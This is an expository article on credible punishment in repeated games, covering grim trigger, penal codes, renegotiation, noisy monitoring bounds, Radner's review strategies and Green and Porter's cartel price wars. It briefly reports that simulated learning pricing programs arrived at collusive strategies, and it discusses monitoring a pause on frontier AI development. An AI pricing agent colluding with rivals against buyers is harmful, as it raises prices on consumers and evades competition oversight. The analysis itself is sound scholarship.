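# Credible retaliation among automated agents that cannot fully observe one another

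## What makes a threat of punishment credible?

In game theory, a threat is credible if the agent making it would have an interest in carrying it out when the occasion arose, or could not avoid doing so. Credibility matters wherever parties could gain from cooperating but have no court to enforce a bargain. Rival firms and states are often in this position, and computer programs that set prices or trade for their owners can be too. Such parties may still keep to an arrangement if each expects the other to retaliate against cheating. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on the incentives that remain after the cheating, which can differ greatly from those beforehand.

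In game theory, an *agent* (or *player*) is anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, and its *payoff* is the number that measures how well it does. A *deviation* is an action that departs from an agreement or an expected pattern of play, usually for a short-term gain. A *punishment* is a change in later behaviour that follows evidence of a deviation and lowers the deviator's payoff.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two agents, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell lists A's payoff first.

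| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if B defects. The same is true for B. If they meet only once, both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

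### A threat that nobody believes

Suppose that A and B play once and see each other's move. Each can then retaliate by giving up 1 to take 2 away from the other. Both announce that they will cooperate and that they will retaliate if the other defects. If B believes this, B expects 2 − 2 = 0 from defecting and 1 from cooperating. The same reasoning applies to A. The announced strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which neither agent has to retaliate.

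If B defects despite the threat, A is left with −1. Retaliating would lower this to −2, recover nothing and influence no later dealings, because there are none. A therefore does not retaliate, and B, who can predict this, defects.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave everyday examples of this difficulty, such as a driver who threatens to bump a car that does not yield and a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents. Neither has any incentive to carry out the threat, before or after the event, because the only benefit comes from the other side believing it. Once the threat has failed, it no longer deters anything, and both sides would like to undo it. Schelling thought vagueness made the problem worse, because if a threat leaves room for judgement about what counts as a violation, the threatened party can foresee that both sides will prefer a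 lenient reading when the time comes. One solution is for the threatener to bind itself in advance, for instance by handing the decision to someone with different incentives.

Reinhard Selten formalised this intuition in 1965. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from some point onward, given what has happened so far. A Nash equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the agents' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody expects to reach. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a survey that accompanied that year's economics prize, credits Schelling's analysis with inspiring this refinement. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires good choices only along the expected course of play, so it can rest on threats that the agents would never carry out. The announcements of A and B form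 such an equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect, because retaliating after a defection costs 1 and earns nothing.

### Repetition and patience

A and B may meet again. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the momentary gain. This argument can be made precise by removing the option of retaliating at a loss and having the two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed last period. Each agent sees exactly what the other did.

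How much the future counts depends on the *discount factor*, δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. A higher δ means more patience. An agent that receives u₀ now, u₁ next period, u₂ after that and so on has an average payoff of

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) puts the total back on the scale of a single period, so a payoff of 1 in every period averages 1. The same δ can account for the chance that the relationship ends. A perfectly patient agent with a 10% chance each period of never meeting the other again should act as if δ were 0.9.

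Under a *trigger strategy*, an agent cooperates until a specified signal appears and then punishes, for a set time or for ever. In the harshest version, which game theorists call grim trigger, a single defection by either agent leads both to defect for ever. Suppose A and B both follow it. An agent that keeps cooperating averages 1. An agent that defects gets 2 at once and then 0 in every later period, for an average of 2(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

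1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

This punishment is credible, unlike the one-off threat. After a defection, each agent expects the other to defect in every later period. An agent that cooperated in one of those periods would get −1 instead of 0 and would not change later play. Punishing is therefore the best reply, and the two strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

No harsher punishment could lower the threshold, because grim trigger already holds a deviator to 0, which an agent can always secure by defecting. The change at the threshold is abrupt. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When δ is below one half, the players defect in every period of every equilibrium. At one half, many other equilibria appear, including permanent cooperation.

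Milder punishments work only if the agents are more patient. If the agents return to cooperation after T periods of mutual defection, the deviator gains 1 today and loses 1 in each of the next T periods, so the condition becomes δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1. One period of punishment is never enough, since δ is less than 1. Two periods suffice if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54. Most of grim trigger's deterrent effect therefore comes from its first few periods, at least for agents somewhat more patient than grim trigger requires.

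Agents must also be more patient when detection is slow. If each agent learned of a defection only after three periods, a deviator would collect 2 three times before the punishment began, and the requirement would rise to δ³ ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.79. The required patience also rises with the number of agents in an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, where n identical firms sell the same product and buyers go to the cheapest. The firms share the monopoly profit until one undercuts the rest, after which they all price at cost. A firm that undercuts takes almost the whole profit for one period instead of a 1/n share in every period, so collusion requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. This threshold is again 1/2 for two firms and rises to 0.9 for ten.

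All of this depends on there being no known last period. If A and B know that they will play exactly twenty times, nothing that happens in the twentieth period can affect later play, so both defect. Play in the nineteenth period then cannot affect the twentieth, so both defect there too, and so on back to the start. By the same reasoning, a chain store facing would-be competitors in one town after another will never fight any of them, although fighting the first few looks like an obvious way to deter the rest. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this disagreement between theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and thought that an account of human behaviour would need some limit on rationality. Later work weakened the conclusion. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a little uncertainty about the other player's payoffs can sustain cooperation in a long but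 finite prisoner's dilemma until near the end. Cooperation is also possible if the agents lack common knowledge of when the game will stop.

### What patient agents can sustain

The calculation for grim trigger is a special case of a result from Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. If agents are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but that the strategies are also subgame perfect. As with A and B, each agent in the one-shot equilibrium is already doing the best it can against the others, so none needs a further incentive to keep playing it.

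Under the stronger *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Game theorists suspected something of the kind in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, hence the name; Robert Aumann supplied a precise and general statement in 1959. In the example game, the lowest payoff one agent can force on the other is 0, the same as the one-shot equilibrium payoff, so no threat is stronger than Friedman's. In other games, harsher punishments are possible. For example, firms that compete by choosing quantities can flood the market and drive profits to zero, well below what they would earn in the one-shot equilibrium.

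The theorem shows which outcomes agents could sustain, but gives no reason to expect one over another. In the example game, very patient agents could settle into an equilibrium in which A defects every fourth period while B keeps cooperating, for average payoffs of about 1.25 to A and 0.5 to B. Grim trigger would be the penalty for any departure from this pattern. Permanent defection by both agents is also an equilibrium.

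### Punishing the agent that fails to punish

Flooding a market hurts the firm that does it. More generally, agents who inflict a punishment below the one-shot equilibrium may be giving something up, so they need a reason to carry it out. One way to provide it is to threaten them too. An agent that fails to punish a deviator becomes a target, as does anyone who fails to punish that agent, and so on indefinitely. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, used such chains to prove the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium when agents do not discount the future. With discounting, the construction can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin explain that the punishments may have to grow more severe at each level of the chain, but discounting limits how much harm future punishments can do. They repaired the theorem for two players by having both minimise each other's best payoff for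 a fixed number of periods. For three or more, they added a condition that leaves room to reward the punishers afterwards.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, simplified this structure by assigning each player one fixed punishment, a prescribed course of play that begins whenever that player deviates. The punishment is the same whatever the deviation was, so there is no need, in Abreu's phrase, to "make the punishment fit the crime." A player triggers its own punishment by departing from the agreed path or by failing to carry out its part in punishing someone else. If it deviates during its own punishment, the punishment restarts. For n players the scheme needs only n + 1 paths, and Abreu proved that schemes of this form can produce every path of play that any subgame-perfect equilibrium can.

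The example game shows how such a penal code works. It needs three paths:

- On the normal path, A and B cooperate in every period.
- On A's punishment path, A cooperates for one period while B defects, and from then on both cooperate.
- On B's punishment path, the roles are the other way round.

When A is punished, it gets −1 for one period and 1 in every later period, an average of −(1 − δ) + δ = 2δ − 1. If A defects on the normal path, it gets 2 now and its punishment starts in the next period. This averages 2(1 − δ) + δ(2δ − 1), which is no more than 1 exactly when δ ≥ 1/2. If A defects during its punishment, it gets 0 instead of −1 in that period, but the punishment starts again in the next. Defecting is then worth δ(2δ − 1) and submitting is worth 2δ − 1, so submitting is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. B earns 2 while punishing A. If B cooperated instead, it would earn only 1, and its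 own punishment would start in the next period.

So one period of this punishment deters as well as permanent mutual defection and requires the same patience. The single period is harsher, since A gets −1 rather than 0, but cooperation resumes afterwards.

### Would the agents call the punishment off?

Subgame perfection rules out punishments that one agent would abandon on its own, but not those that the agents would agree to abandon together. Under grim trigger, a defection leaves both A and B with 0 forever, so the innocent agent suffers as much as the guilty one. If they can talk, either could propose to ignore the defection and go back to getting 1 each. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, imagine the offer as "just this once". An agent that expects the other to make or accept this offer has no reason to fear the punishment.

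*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues on grounds of consistency that agents who believe they can sustain cooperation are unlikely to give it up for good because one of them once cheated, even if they had agreed beforehand that they would. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which a subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never prescribes a course of play that is strictly worse for both agents than another course it prescribes after some other history. Grim trigger fails because the play it prescribes gives each agent a payoff of 1 after some histories and 0 after others.

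The penal code passes the renegotiation test because B does better by punishing A than by forgiving it immediately. During the punishment B averages 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ, compared with 1 from immediate forgiveness. With δ = 0.8, A averages 0.6 and B averages 1.2, so A would like to cancel the punishment but B would refuse. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that, in general, patient players can sustain any outcome covered by the folk theorem through an equilibrium in which the punisher always gains from punishing. Farrell and Maskin, who had claimed the contrary in early versions of their work, accepted the correction. They add that in the prisoner's dilemma the possibility of renegotiation does not raise the patience that cooperation requires.

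Renegotiation limits cooperation more in other games. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they pick the same thing. Two players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win. Random play gives them only 1/3 each, but no better outcome survives renegotiation, because a punisher can never hold an offender below the punisher's own payoff. Collusion between two firms is an intermediate case. In Farrell and Maskin's model, patient firms that choose quantities can share the monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they choose prices, each needs almost a third.

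Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's sufficient conditions and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The calculation for A and B does not depend on that proof. There is also no single accepted definition of what renegotiation rules out, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes a satisfactory treatment as "a longstanding challenge". For agents that can communicate, it still seems fairly safe to conclude that a punishment that benefits the punisher is more believable than one that ruins both sides.

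Grim trigger only requires the deviator to act in its own interest, but the penal code also requires the deviator, A, to cooperate for a period while B defects. A will do this only if it understands that its punishment has begun, so both agents must agree on who deviated and when. They agree automatically if each sees every action.

### Three requirements, and what the agents observe

Deterrence by punishment has three requirements. First, a deviation must change what other agents observe. Second, an agent that observes the change must be willing to punish alone, even after any attempt to dissuade it. Third, the deviator must lose more from the punishment than it gains from the deviation, after discounting. Grim trigger between A and B meets the first requirement by assumption and the third whenever δ ≥ 1/2, but renegotiation makes the second difficult to meet.

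Outside simple models, the first requirement is often the hardest to meet. Schelling wrote, "Fulfillment is not always observable," and gave the example of a bribed voter in a secret election. The briber cannot see the vote, so he may have to base payment on the election result. But that result depends on many other voters, so a bribed voter who votes as promised may go unpaid, and one who doesn't may still be paid.

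*Monitoring* is the rule that turns the agents' actions into the signals they observe. Monitoring is *perfect* if each agent sees the others' actions, as A and B have done so far. It is *imperfect* if the signals are noisy, so that a bad signal can follow good behaviour or the reverse. Imperfect monitoring can be public or private. Two firms that have agreed to restrict output have *public monitoring* if both watch a market price that also moves with demand. The price is a noisy signal, but both firms see it, so each knows when the other has reason to punish. The firms have *private monitoring* if each sees only its own sales. A firm whose sales collapse then does not know whether its rival has cheated, or whether the rival has noticed anything unusual.

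## When can a deviation be detected?

Suppose A and B no longer see each other's moves, only noisy signals of them. A single signal may never show for certain whether A defected, but B can still base a punishment on it if defecting makes bad signals more likely. The *detectability* of a deviation is how much it changes the signals' probabilities. It is zero if every signal is equally likely after the deviation and after compliance.

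### A deviation that leaves no trace

Suppose the signal about A is either "good" or "bad". It is good nine times in ten when A cooperates and one time in ten when A defects. Suppose A also has a third option, covert defection, which gives A the same payoff as ordinary defection but produces good signals as often as cooperation does.

| A's action | Gain to A over cooperating | Chance of a good signal | Chance of a bad signal |
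|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Defect openly | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Defect covertly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

B announces that it will reduce A's payoff by L after every bad signal. Open defection raises A's expected loss from 0.1L to 0.9L, so any L of at least 1.25 deters it. Covert defection leaves the expected loss at 0.1L, so A gains 1 from it however large L is. A harsher punishment only lowers A's expected payoff by the same amount whether A cooperates or defects covertly.

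More elaborate punishments fail for the same reason. B may look at a long record of signals, or vary the punishment at random, but its behaviour can depend on A's action only through the signals. After defecting covertly, A can carry on as if it had cooperated and expect the same future, so it keeps the immediate gain without any expected loss later. The example also requires that B cannot observe its own payoffs during the relationship, because a visible loss would itself be a signal.

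### Telling one agent's actions apart

A deviation can also escape punishment even when each action would be detectable on its own. For example, a firm may have agreed with a rival to limit its output, when both see only the market price. Producing more than agreed gains the firm 1, and producing less costs it 0.5.

| Firm's output | High price | Middle price | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| As agreed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
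| More than agreed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Less than agreed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Punishing low prices can deter a firm from overproducing but lead it to produce too little instead. A penalty of 5 after a low price is just large enough to deter overproduction, which raises the expected penalty from 1.5 to 2.5. But underproduction lowers the expected penalty to 0.5, which saves the firm 1 and costs it only 0.5.

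No other scheme does better, because the first row is the average of the other two. A firm that tosses a coin to choose between overproducing and underproducing generates exactly the same price distribution as a firm that complies, so other firms cannot detect the deviation from prices. The deviating firm gains 0.25 per period on average.

The *individual full-rank condition* rules this out. It requires that, when the other agents' actions are held fixed, the rows for one agent's actions are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. This requires at least as many possible signals as that agent has actions. The condition comes from the folk theorem that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved for public monitoring in 1994. According to a summary of that work, *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2010), the condition is meant to ensure that the signals can distinguish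 a player's possible actions. When it holds, one can attach rewards and penalties to the signals so that each action has whatever expected consequence is needed to make the agreed action worth choosing.

In the example, changing the first row to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 is enough, because the middle price is then more common when the firm complies. An extreme price has a probability of 0.4 under compliance and 0.6 under either deviation, so the firms can punish both extremes, and a penalty of 5 deters both deviations.

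Full rank is a stronger condition than deterrence needs. If two ways of cheating look the same but differ from compliance, full rank fails, yet one punishment can deter both. Deterrence depends on no deviation, including a random mixture of deviations, reproducing the signals of the agreed action. The 1994 theorem also needs a condition on telling one player's deviations from another's.

Full rank also does not measure how much a deviation changes the signal probabilities. The condition holds if cheating raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 90%, and also if it raises it from 10% to 10.1%. For a given quality of monitoring, the theorem shows that some degree of patience is enough, but the required δ could be extremely close to 1.

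### How strong can incentives be when signals are noisy?

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that takes patience and monitoring quality into account together. In any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and for any deviation by any player,

deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

The *deviation gain* is an agent's average immediate gain per period, ignoring any punishment, from a policy such as defecting whenever it is supposed to cooperate. If this gain exceeds the right-hand side, no system of rewards and punishments can make the agent comply.

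The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the combined weight of all later periods relative to the present one. It is 1 when δ = 0.5, 9 when δ = 0.9 and 99 when δ = 0.99.

Detectability now needs a number. Sugaya and Wolitzky use the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If p(y) is the probability of signal y under compliance and q(y) its probability under the deviation, then

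detectability = the sum over all signals y of (p(y) − q(y))² / p(y).

For open defection in the first table, detectability is 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1, or about 7.1. For covert defection it is 0. Because the formula divides by p(y), the same change in probability is stronger evidence when the signal is rare under compliance. An alarm whose probability rises from 5% to 15% gives a detectability of about 0.21, while one that rises from 45% to 55% gives about 0.04.

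*Payoff variance* is the variance of an agent's per-period payoff over the expected course of play. Signals deter deviation only if good signals lead to a better future than bad ones. If A received 1 in every period whatever the signals were, it would have no reason to cooperate. When bad signals sometimes follow good behaviour, even agents that cooperate will sometimes get the worse future, so their payoffs will vary.

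The theorem assumes that any signal that can follow one action can also follow every other action, so no signal is conclusive. It is therefore not contradicted by grim trigger under perfect monitoring, where A receives 1 in every period and still cooperates. Perfect monitoring is the limiting case in which detectability becomes infinite and the variance can shrink to zero.

#### Why the bound holds

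The proof follows the variance of an agent's future payoff. If a deviation gains g today, then the agent's expected future must be worse after deviating, by enough to cancel the gain. That is possible only if the future depends on today's signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected loss from deviating is at most

√[ detectability × variance of the future payoff due to today's signal ].

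To deter a deviation, a nearly uninformative signal must therefore have a very large effect on future payoffs. In average payoffs, today's gain g has weight 1 − δ and the future has weight δ, so the variance in future payoffs due to today's signal must be at least ((1 − δ)/δ)² × g²/detectability.

Each later signal must also contribute variance. All this uncertainty about future payoffs must eventually appear as variation in the payoffs the agent receives, and that variation is limited. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive the bound by adding up the variance required over time and comparing the total with the variance available.

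Adding up incentives over the whole game gives a tighter bound than looking at one moment. The agents could create a strong incentive in period 10 by making future payoffs depend almost entirely on that period's signal, but the same payoffs could not also depend as heavily on the signals in periods 9 and 11. Earlier bounds treated each history separately and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), while this one grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ).

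#### Why it covers public and private monitoring

The proof does not depend on who sees the signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky replace the original game with a *blind game*, in which a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately recommends an action to each player, while the players see no signals. The mediator can use all the information that anyone had in the original game, and the players, knowing less, have fewer ways to choose a good moment to cheat. Any equilibrium outcome of the original game is therefore also an equilibrium outcome of the blind game, so any limit on the blind game's equilibrium outcomes also applies to those of the original game.

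Real agents may do considerably worse than the mediator. For example, if the mediator had to rely on the players' own reports of what they saw, a cheat could also falsify its report. The paper gives a tighter version of the bound for this case, counting only the evidence that the cheat's most effective lie could not hide.

#### Speed and group size

A rough guide is to compare detectability with 1 − δ. If detectability is much smaller, the agents behave almost as if each period were the last. If it is much larger, they can sustain almost any outcome that is better for them than the one-shot equilibria, at least under public monitoring with an independent signal of each agent's action. This result also requires that no signal is too rare and that the payoffs allow the agents to be rewarded separately.

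Faster interaction therefore makes deterrence easier only if each move remains nearly as visible as before. If two agents move ten times as often while evidence about their conduct accumulates at the same rate per hour, each period is shorter and 1 − δ falls to about a tenth. The detectability of a deviation lasting one period also falls to about a tenth, so the ratio between the two hardly changes.

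Large groups face a related difficulty when members must infer what many others did from one noisy total. In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky study groups in which independent noise affects each player. They measure monitoring by its channel capacity, the most information that the signals can carry about the actions. Cooperation is impossible if this capacity, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate. Doubling a group's size without improving its monitoring halves the capacity per member.

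### The limit for A and B

Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the theorem with a prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs as the game between A and B. Each agent's action produces its own signal, which is right with probability π. The detectability of defection is then

D = (2π − 1)² / (π(1 − π)).

In this game each act of cooperation adds exactly 1 to the two agents' combined payoff. If they are in symmetric positions, the average payoff w is therefore also the share of periods in which each cooperates. An agent that always defected would gain 1 in each of those periods, so its deviation gain is w and the detectability of this policy is wD. Putting these into the bound and simplifying gives

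w ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × D × payoff variance.

For a given w of at least one half, the variance is largest, at (1 − w)(4 + w), when one agent cooperates and the other defects in every period in which they don't both cooperate. This maximum falls to zero as w approaches 1, so A and B can never reach full cooperation while the signals are noisy. If no period went badly for either of them, their payoffs would not depend on the signals.

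Sugaya and Wolitzky simplify the result to a formula in which the average payoff is at most the larger of 1/2 and

1 − (1/5) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

At δ = 0.9, the formula gives about 0.997 for π = 0.9, 0.87 for π = 0.6 and 0.5 for π = 0.55. The last figure is lower than the theorem justifies because of an algebra error. If c is the share of periods in which both cooperate and K is (5/2) × δ/(1 − δ) × D, the derivation reaches c ≤ K(1 − c) and concludes that c ≤ 1 − 1/K, but the inequality implies only c ≤ K/(1 + K). The error does not affect the theorem, and solving w ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × D × (1 − w)(4 + w) directly avoids it.

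| Signal accuracy π | Detectability D | Limit from the published formula | Limit from the theorem, solved directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.11 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The difference matters only when monitoring is poor. On either calculation, signals that are right 90% of the time rule out very little of the gains from cooperation, while signals barely better than a coin toss rule out a large part. Patience can make up for poor signals. With π = 0.55, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the limit from 0.63 to 0.95.

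These figures are upper limits. A limit of 0.63 means that no equilibrium gives A and B a higher average, and possibly none gives them more than the 0 they get from permanent defection. The conditions known to be sufficient for a payoff can be much stronger than the necessary ones. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare the two in a version of this game with public signals and very frequent moves. For each agent to average 0.9, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be at least about 2, but their positive result guarantees that payoff only when the ratio reaches about 340. The gap exists partly because the bound is a general theorem that does not use the structure of the prisoner's dilemma.

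### Pooling evidence over time

An agent that learns little from one signal can wait for more. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analysed this for an employer who sees whether a worker's task succeeds each period but not how hard the worker tried. The employer acts on the accumulated record, which Radner compares to a "statistical quality control chart".

Radner's *review strategy* has four parts:

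- The employer pays a fixed wage for a review phase of R periods, whatever happens during it.
- At the end, the employer counts the successes. The quota is the number expected from a diligent worker, less a margin of error.
- If the worker meets the quota, a new review begins.
- If not, both sides revert to the one-shot equilibrium for a penalty phase, and then a new review begins.

The margin has to be wide enough that a diligent worker seldom fails through bad luck, but too narrow for a lazy one to pass. Radner makes it grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. Chance fluctuations in the number of successes grow with the square root, so in a long review the margin almost always covers them, even though it shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the quota. If both sides are patient enough, a long enough review brings them as close as they like to the efficient outcome.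 The employer also has a reason to pay the agreed wage, because if it doesn't, the worker reverts for a time to one-shot equilibrium behaviour, which leaves the employer worse off.

Long reviews delay punishment, and discounting weakens a punishment that comes late. Suppose that an alarm sounds in 5% of periods when an agent complies and in 15% when it cheats. By the usual normal approximation, an observer needs about 90 observations to distinguish the two with a 5% chance of error each way, with a cut-off at about eight alarms. A penalty 90 periods away keeps about 40% of its weight if δ = 0.99, but less than a ten-thousandth if δ = 0.9, so an agent with the lower δ has almost no reason to care about the result.

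The review also creates opportunities to cheat. An agent with only two alarms after 85 observations cannot reach eight in the remaining five, so it can cheat for the rest of the review without risk. A compliant agent will be in this position about one time in five. An agent that already has eight alarms has failed and has nothing more to lose before the penalty begins. Radner recognised both problems. The employer could give the worker a share of the proceeds from successes above the quota and make the penalty longer the further the worker falls short.

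Another remedy is to hide the running score. An agent that does not know whether it has passed must keep behaving as if the next observation might matter. This requires signals that the agent cannot see and someone trusted to keep the count. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that when the parties are very patient, such secrecy gains little over reacting openly to each public signal. Pooling observations makes the evidence more precise, but each review then has to carry a larger reward or punishment, and the two effects nearly cancel.

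Their result is that, with a finite set of actions, the losses from imperfect monitoring shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ as δ approaches 1, with or without secrecy. Hiding the signals improves on this by at most a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The result also depends on being able to punish one party by shifting future benefits to another. Withholding feedback does bring large gains in models where that is impossible, and in some models with less patient agents. The bound from 2023 still applies to secret reviews, because the mediator in the blind game can already pool and conceal signals.

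### Detection need not be near certain

An agent that weighs expected gains and losses will comply if

(increase in the chance of punishment caused by deviating) × (loss from punishment) ≥ gain from deviating.

When there are no false alarms, meaning signals of a deviation when none took place, the first term is the probability of detection. Suppose A and B face random, error-free inspections and defect for ever once an inspection finds a defection. With δ = 0.9, A loses the equivalent of 9 in today's payoffs from permanent defection and gains 1 from a single defection, so inspecting one period in nine, chosen unpredictably, is enough to deter A. With δ = 0.99, one in 99 is enough.

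*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a possible agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. Either country could secretly resume work, which Gan calls a breakout. Monitoring produces findings at random times, at a rate that depends on how much the countries spend on it. If a finding arrives before the breakout succeeds, the other country can restart its own programme, starting an open race.

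In the paper's example, each country receives 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if its breakout succeeds and 1.0 in an open race. A successful breakout therefore gains 0.7 over compliance, while discovery reduces the payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. Breaking out and complying have the same expected payoff when the probability of timely discovery is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The threat to restart is credible because a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances receives only 0.6, compared with 1.0 in an open race.

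At this threshold a breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time. The agreement holds because a country does not gain on average by breaking out, which is little reassurance to a government that doubts whether its rival makes the same calculation. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which on Gan's figures would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even with the most monitoring that both would willingly pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would have about an even chance of success.

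Deterrence depends on the time available for detection as much as on the rate of findings. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. About one finding every 31 months gives a 32% chance of discovering the attempt in time, which is enough to deter it. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring has to become more intensive to keep the chance of timely discovery at 32%, and in the main example the cost of monitoring exceeds the gain from cooperation after month 18.9.

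Even perfect monitoring doesn't help if the country that discovers a breakout would rather not respond. Gan also considers a scenario in which an open race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would then prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to retaliate is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

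Gan chose the payoffs for illustration rather than estimating them, so the 32% is not a target for a real treaty. The more general point, that deterrence can work with a modest chance of detection, doesn't depend on those numbers, but it does assume that every reported breakout is real. An inspector who reported a breakout that had not happened could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

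## What do false alarms cost when all agents see the same signal?

Agents that punish on noisy evidence will sometimes punish when nobody has cheated. If they all see the same signal, they agree on when the punishment starts and ends, but false alarms still reduce the gains from cooperation. The size of the loss depends on whether the signal shows who deviated and on how often the agents act.

### Price wars without cheating

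Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members sell an identical product and each choose how much to produce. As in the earlier example of public monitoring, they all see only the market price, which depends on random demand as well as their output. The firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. If the market price falls below the trigger, every firm returns to its one-shot equilibrium output for a fixed number of periods, and then they all restrict output again.

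A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. In equilibrium, the profit from a little extra output equals the expected loss from the higher risk of a price war. Weak demand can also push the price below the trigger, so price wars occasionally break out even though every firm has kept to the agreement.

Each firm can work out that cheating is unprofitable for the others, so it attributes a low price to weak demand rather than cheating. In Green and Porter's words, "no firm ever defects from the cartel". The firms fight the price war anyway, because if low prices did not trigger one, each firm would gain by overproducing. As with grim trigger, the war is credible because no firm gains by making peace alone, but the temptation to renegotiate must be especially strong when everyone knows that nobody cheated.

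In the model, a stable cartel produces repeated price collapses. Economists had usually taken this pattern as a sign that firms kept trying and failing to form a cartel, and some concluded that competition authorities had no need to step in. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. They illustrate the model with a case in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks, so wars break out about once a year. Porter's estimates for the rail cartel were roughly the same. But the railways also collected figures on each member's market share, which gave them evidence about individual firms that the model leaves out (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007, *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*). Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, reports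 that simulated pricing programs that learn by trial and error have arrived at strategies much like Green and Porter's.

### The price of a false alarm

The prisoner's dilemma between A and B shows how large the loss can be. Suppose neither sees the other's move, but both hear an alarm that sounds 5% of the time when both cooperate and 50% of the time when one defects.

Suppose first that one alarm ends cooperation for good. Let V be the average payoff of an agent while cooperation lasts. It gets 1 today, and with probability 0.95 there is no alarm and it can expect V again:

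V = (1 − δ) + 0.95δV, so V = (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.95δ).

An agent that defects once gets 2 today, but cooperation then survives with probability 0.5. Defecting is unprofitable if the loss from the extra risk, 0.45δV, is at least the gain, 1 − δ. Substituting the formula for V gives 0.45δ ≥ 1 − 0.95δ, or δ ≥ 1/1.4, which is about 0.71. Under perfect monitoring the threshold was 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, this scheme gives each agent 0.1/0.145, or about 0.69. The first false alarm comes after 20 periods on average, and the agents defect forever after it. More patient agents do worse, getting 0.17 at δ = 0.99, because they put more weight on the periods of defection.

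A and B can do better with a milder punishment. Let L be the amount by which an alarm lowers an agent's average payoff from the next period on. Deterrence requires 0.45δL ≥ 1 − δ, so the smallest sufficient punishment is L = (1 − δ)/(0.45δ). With that punishment,

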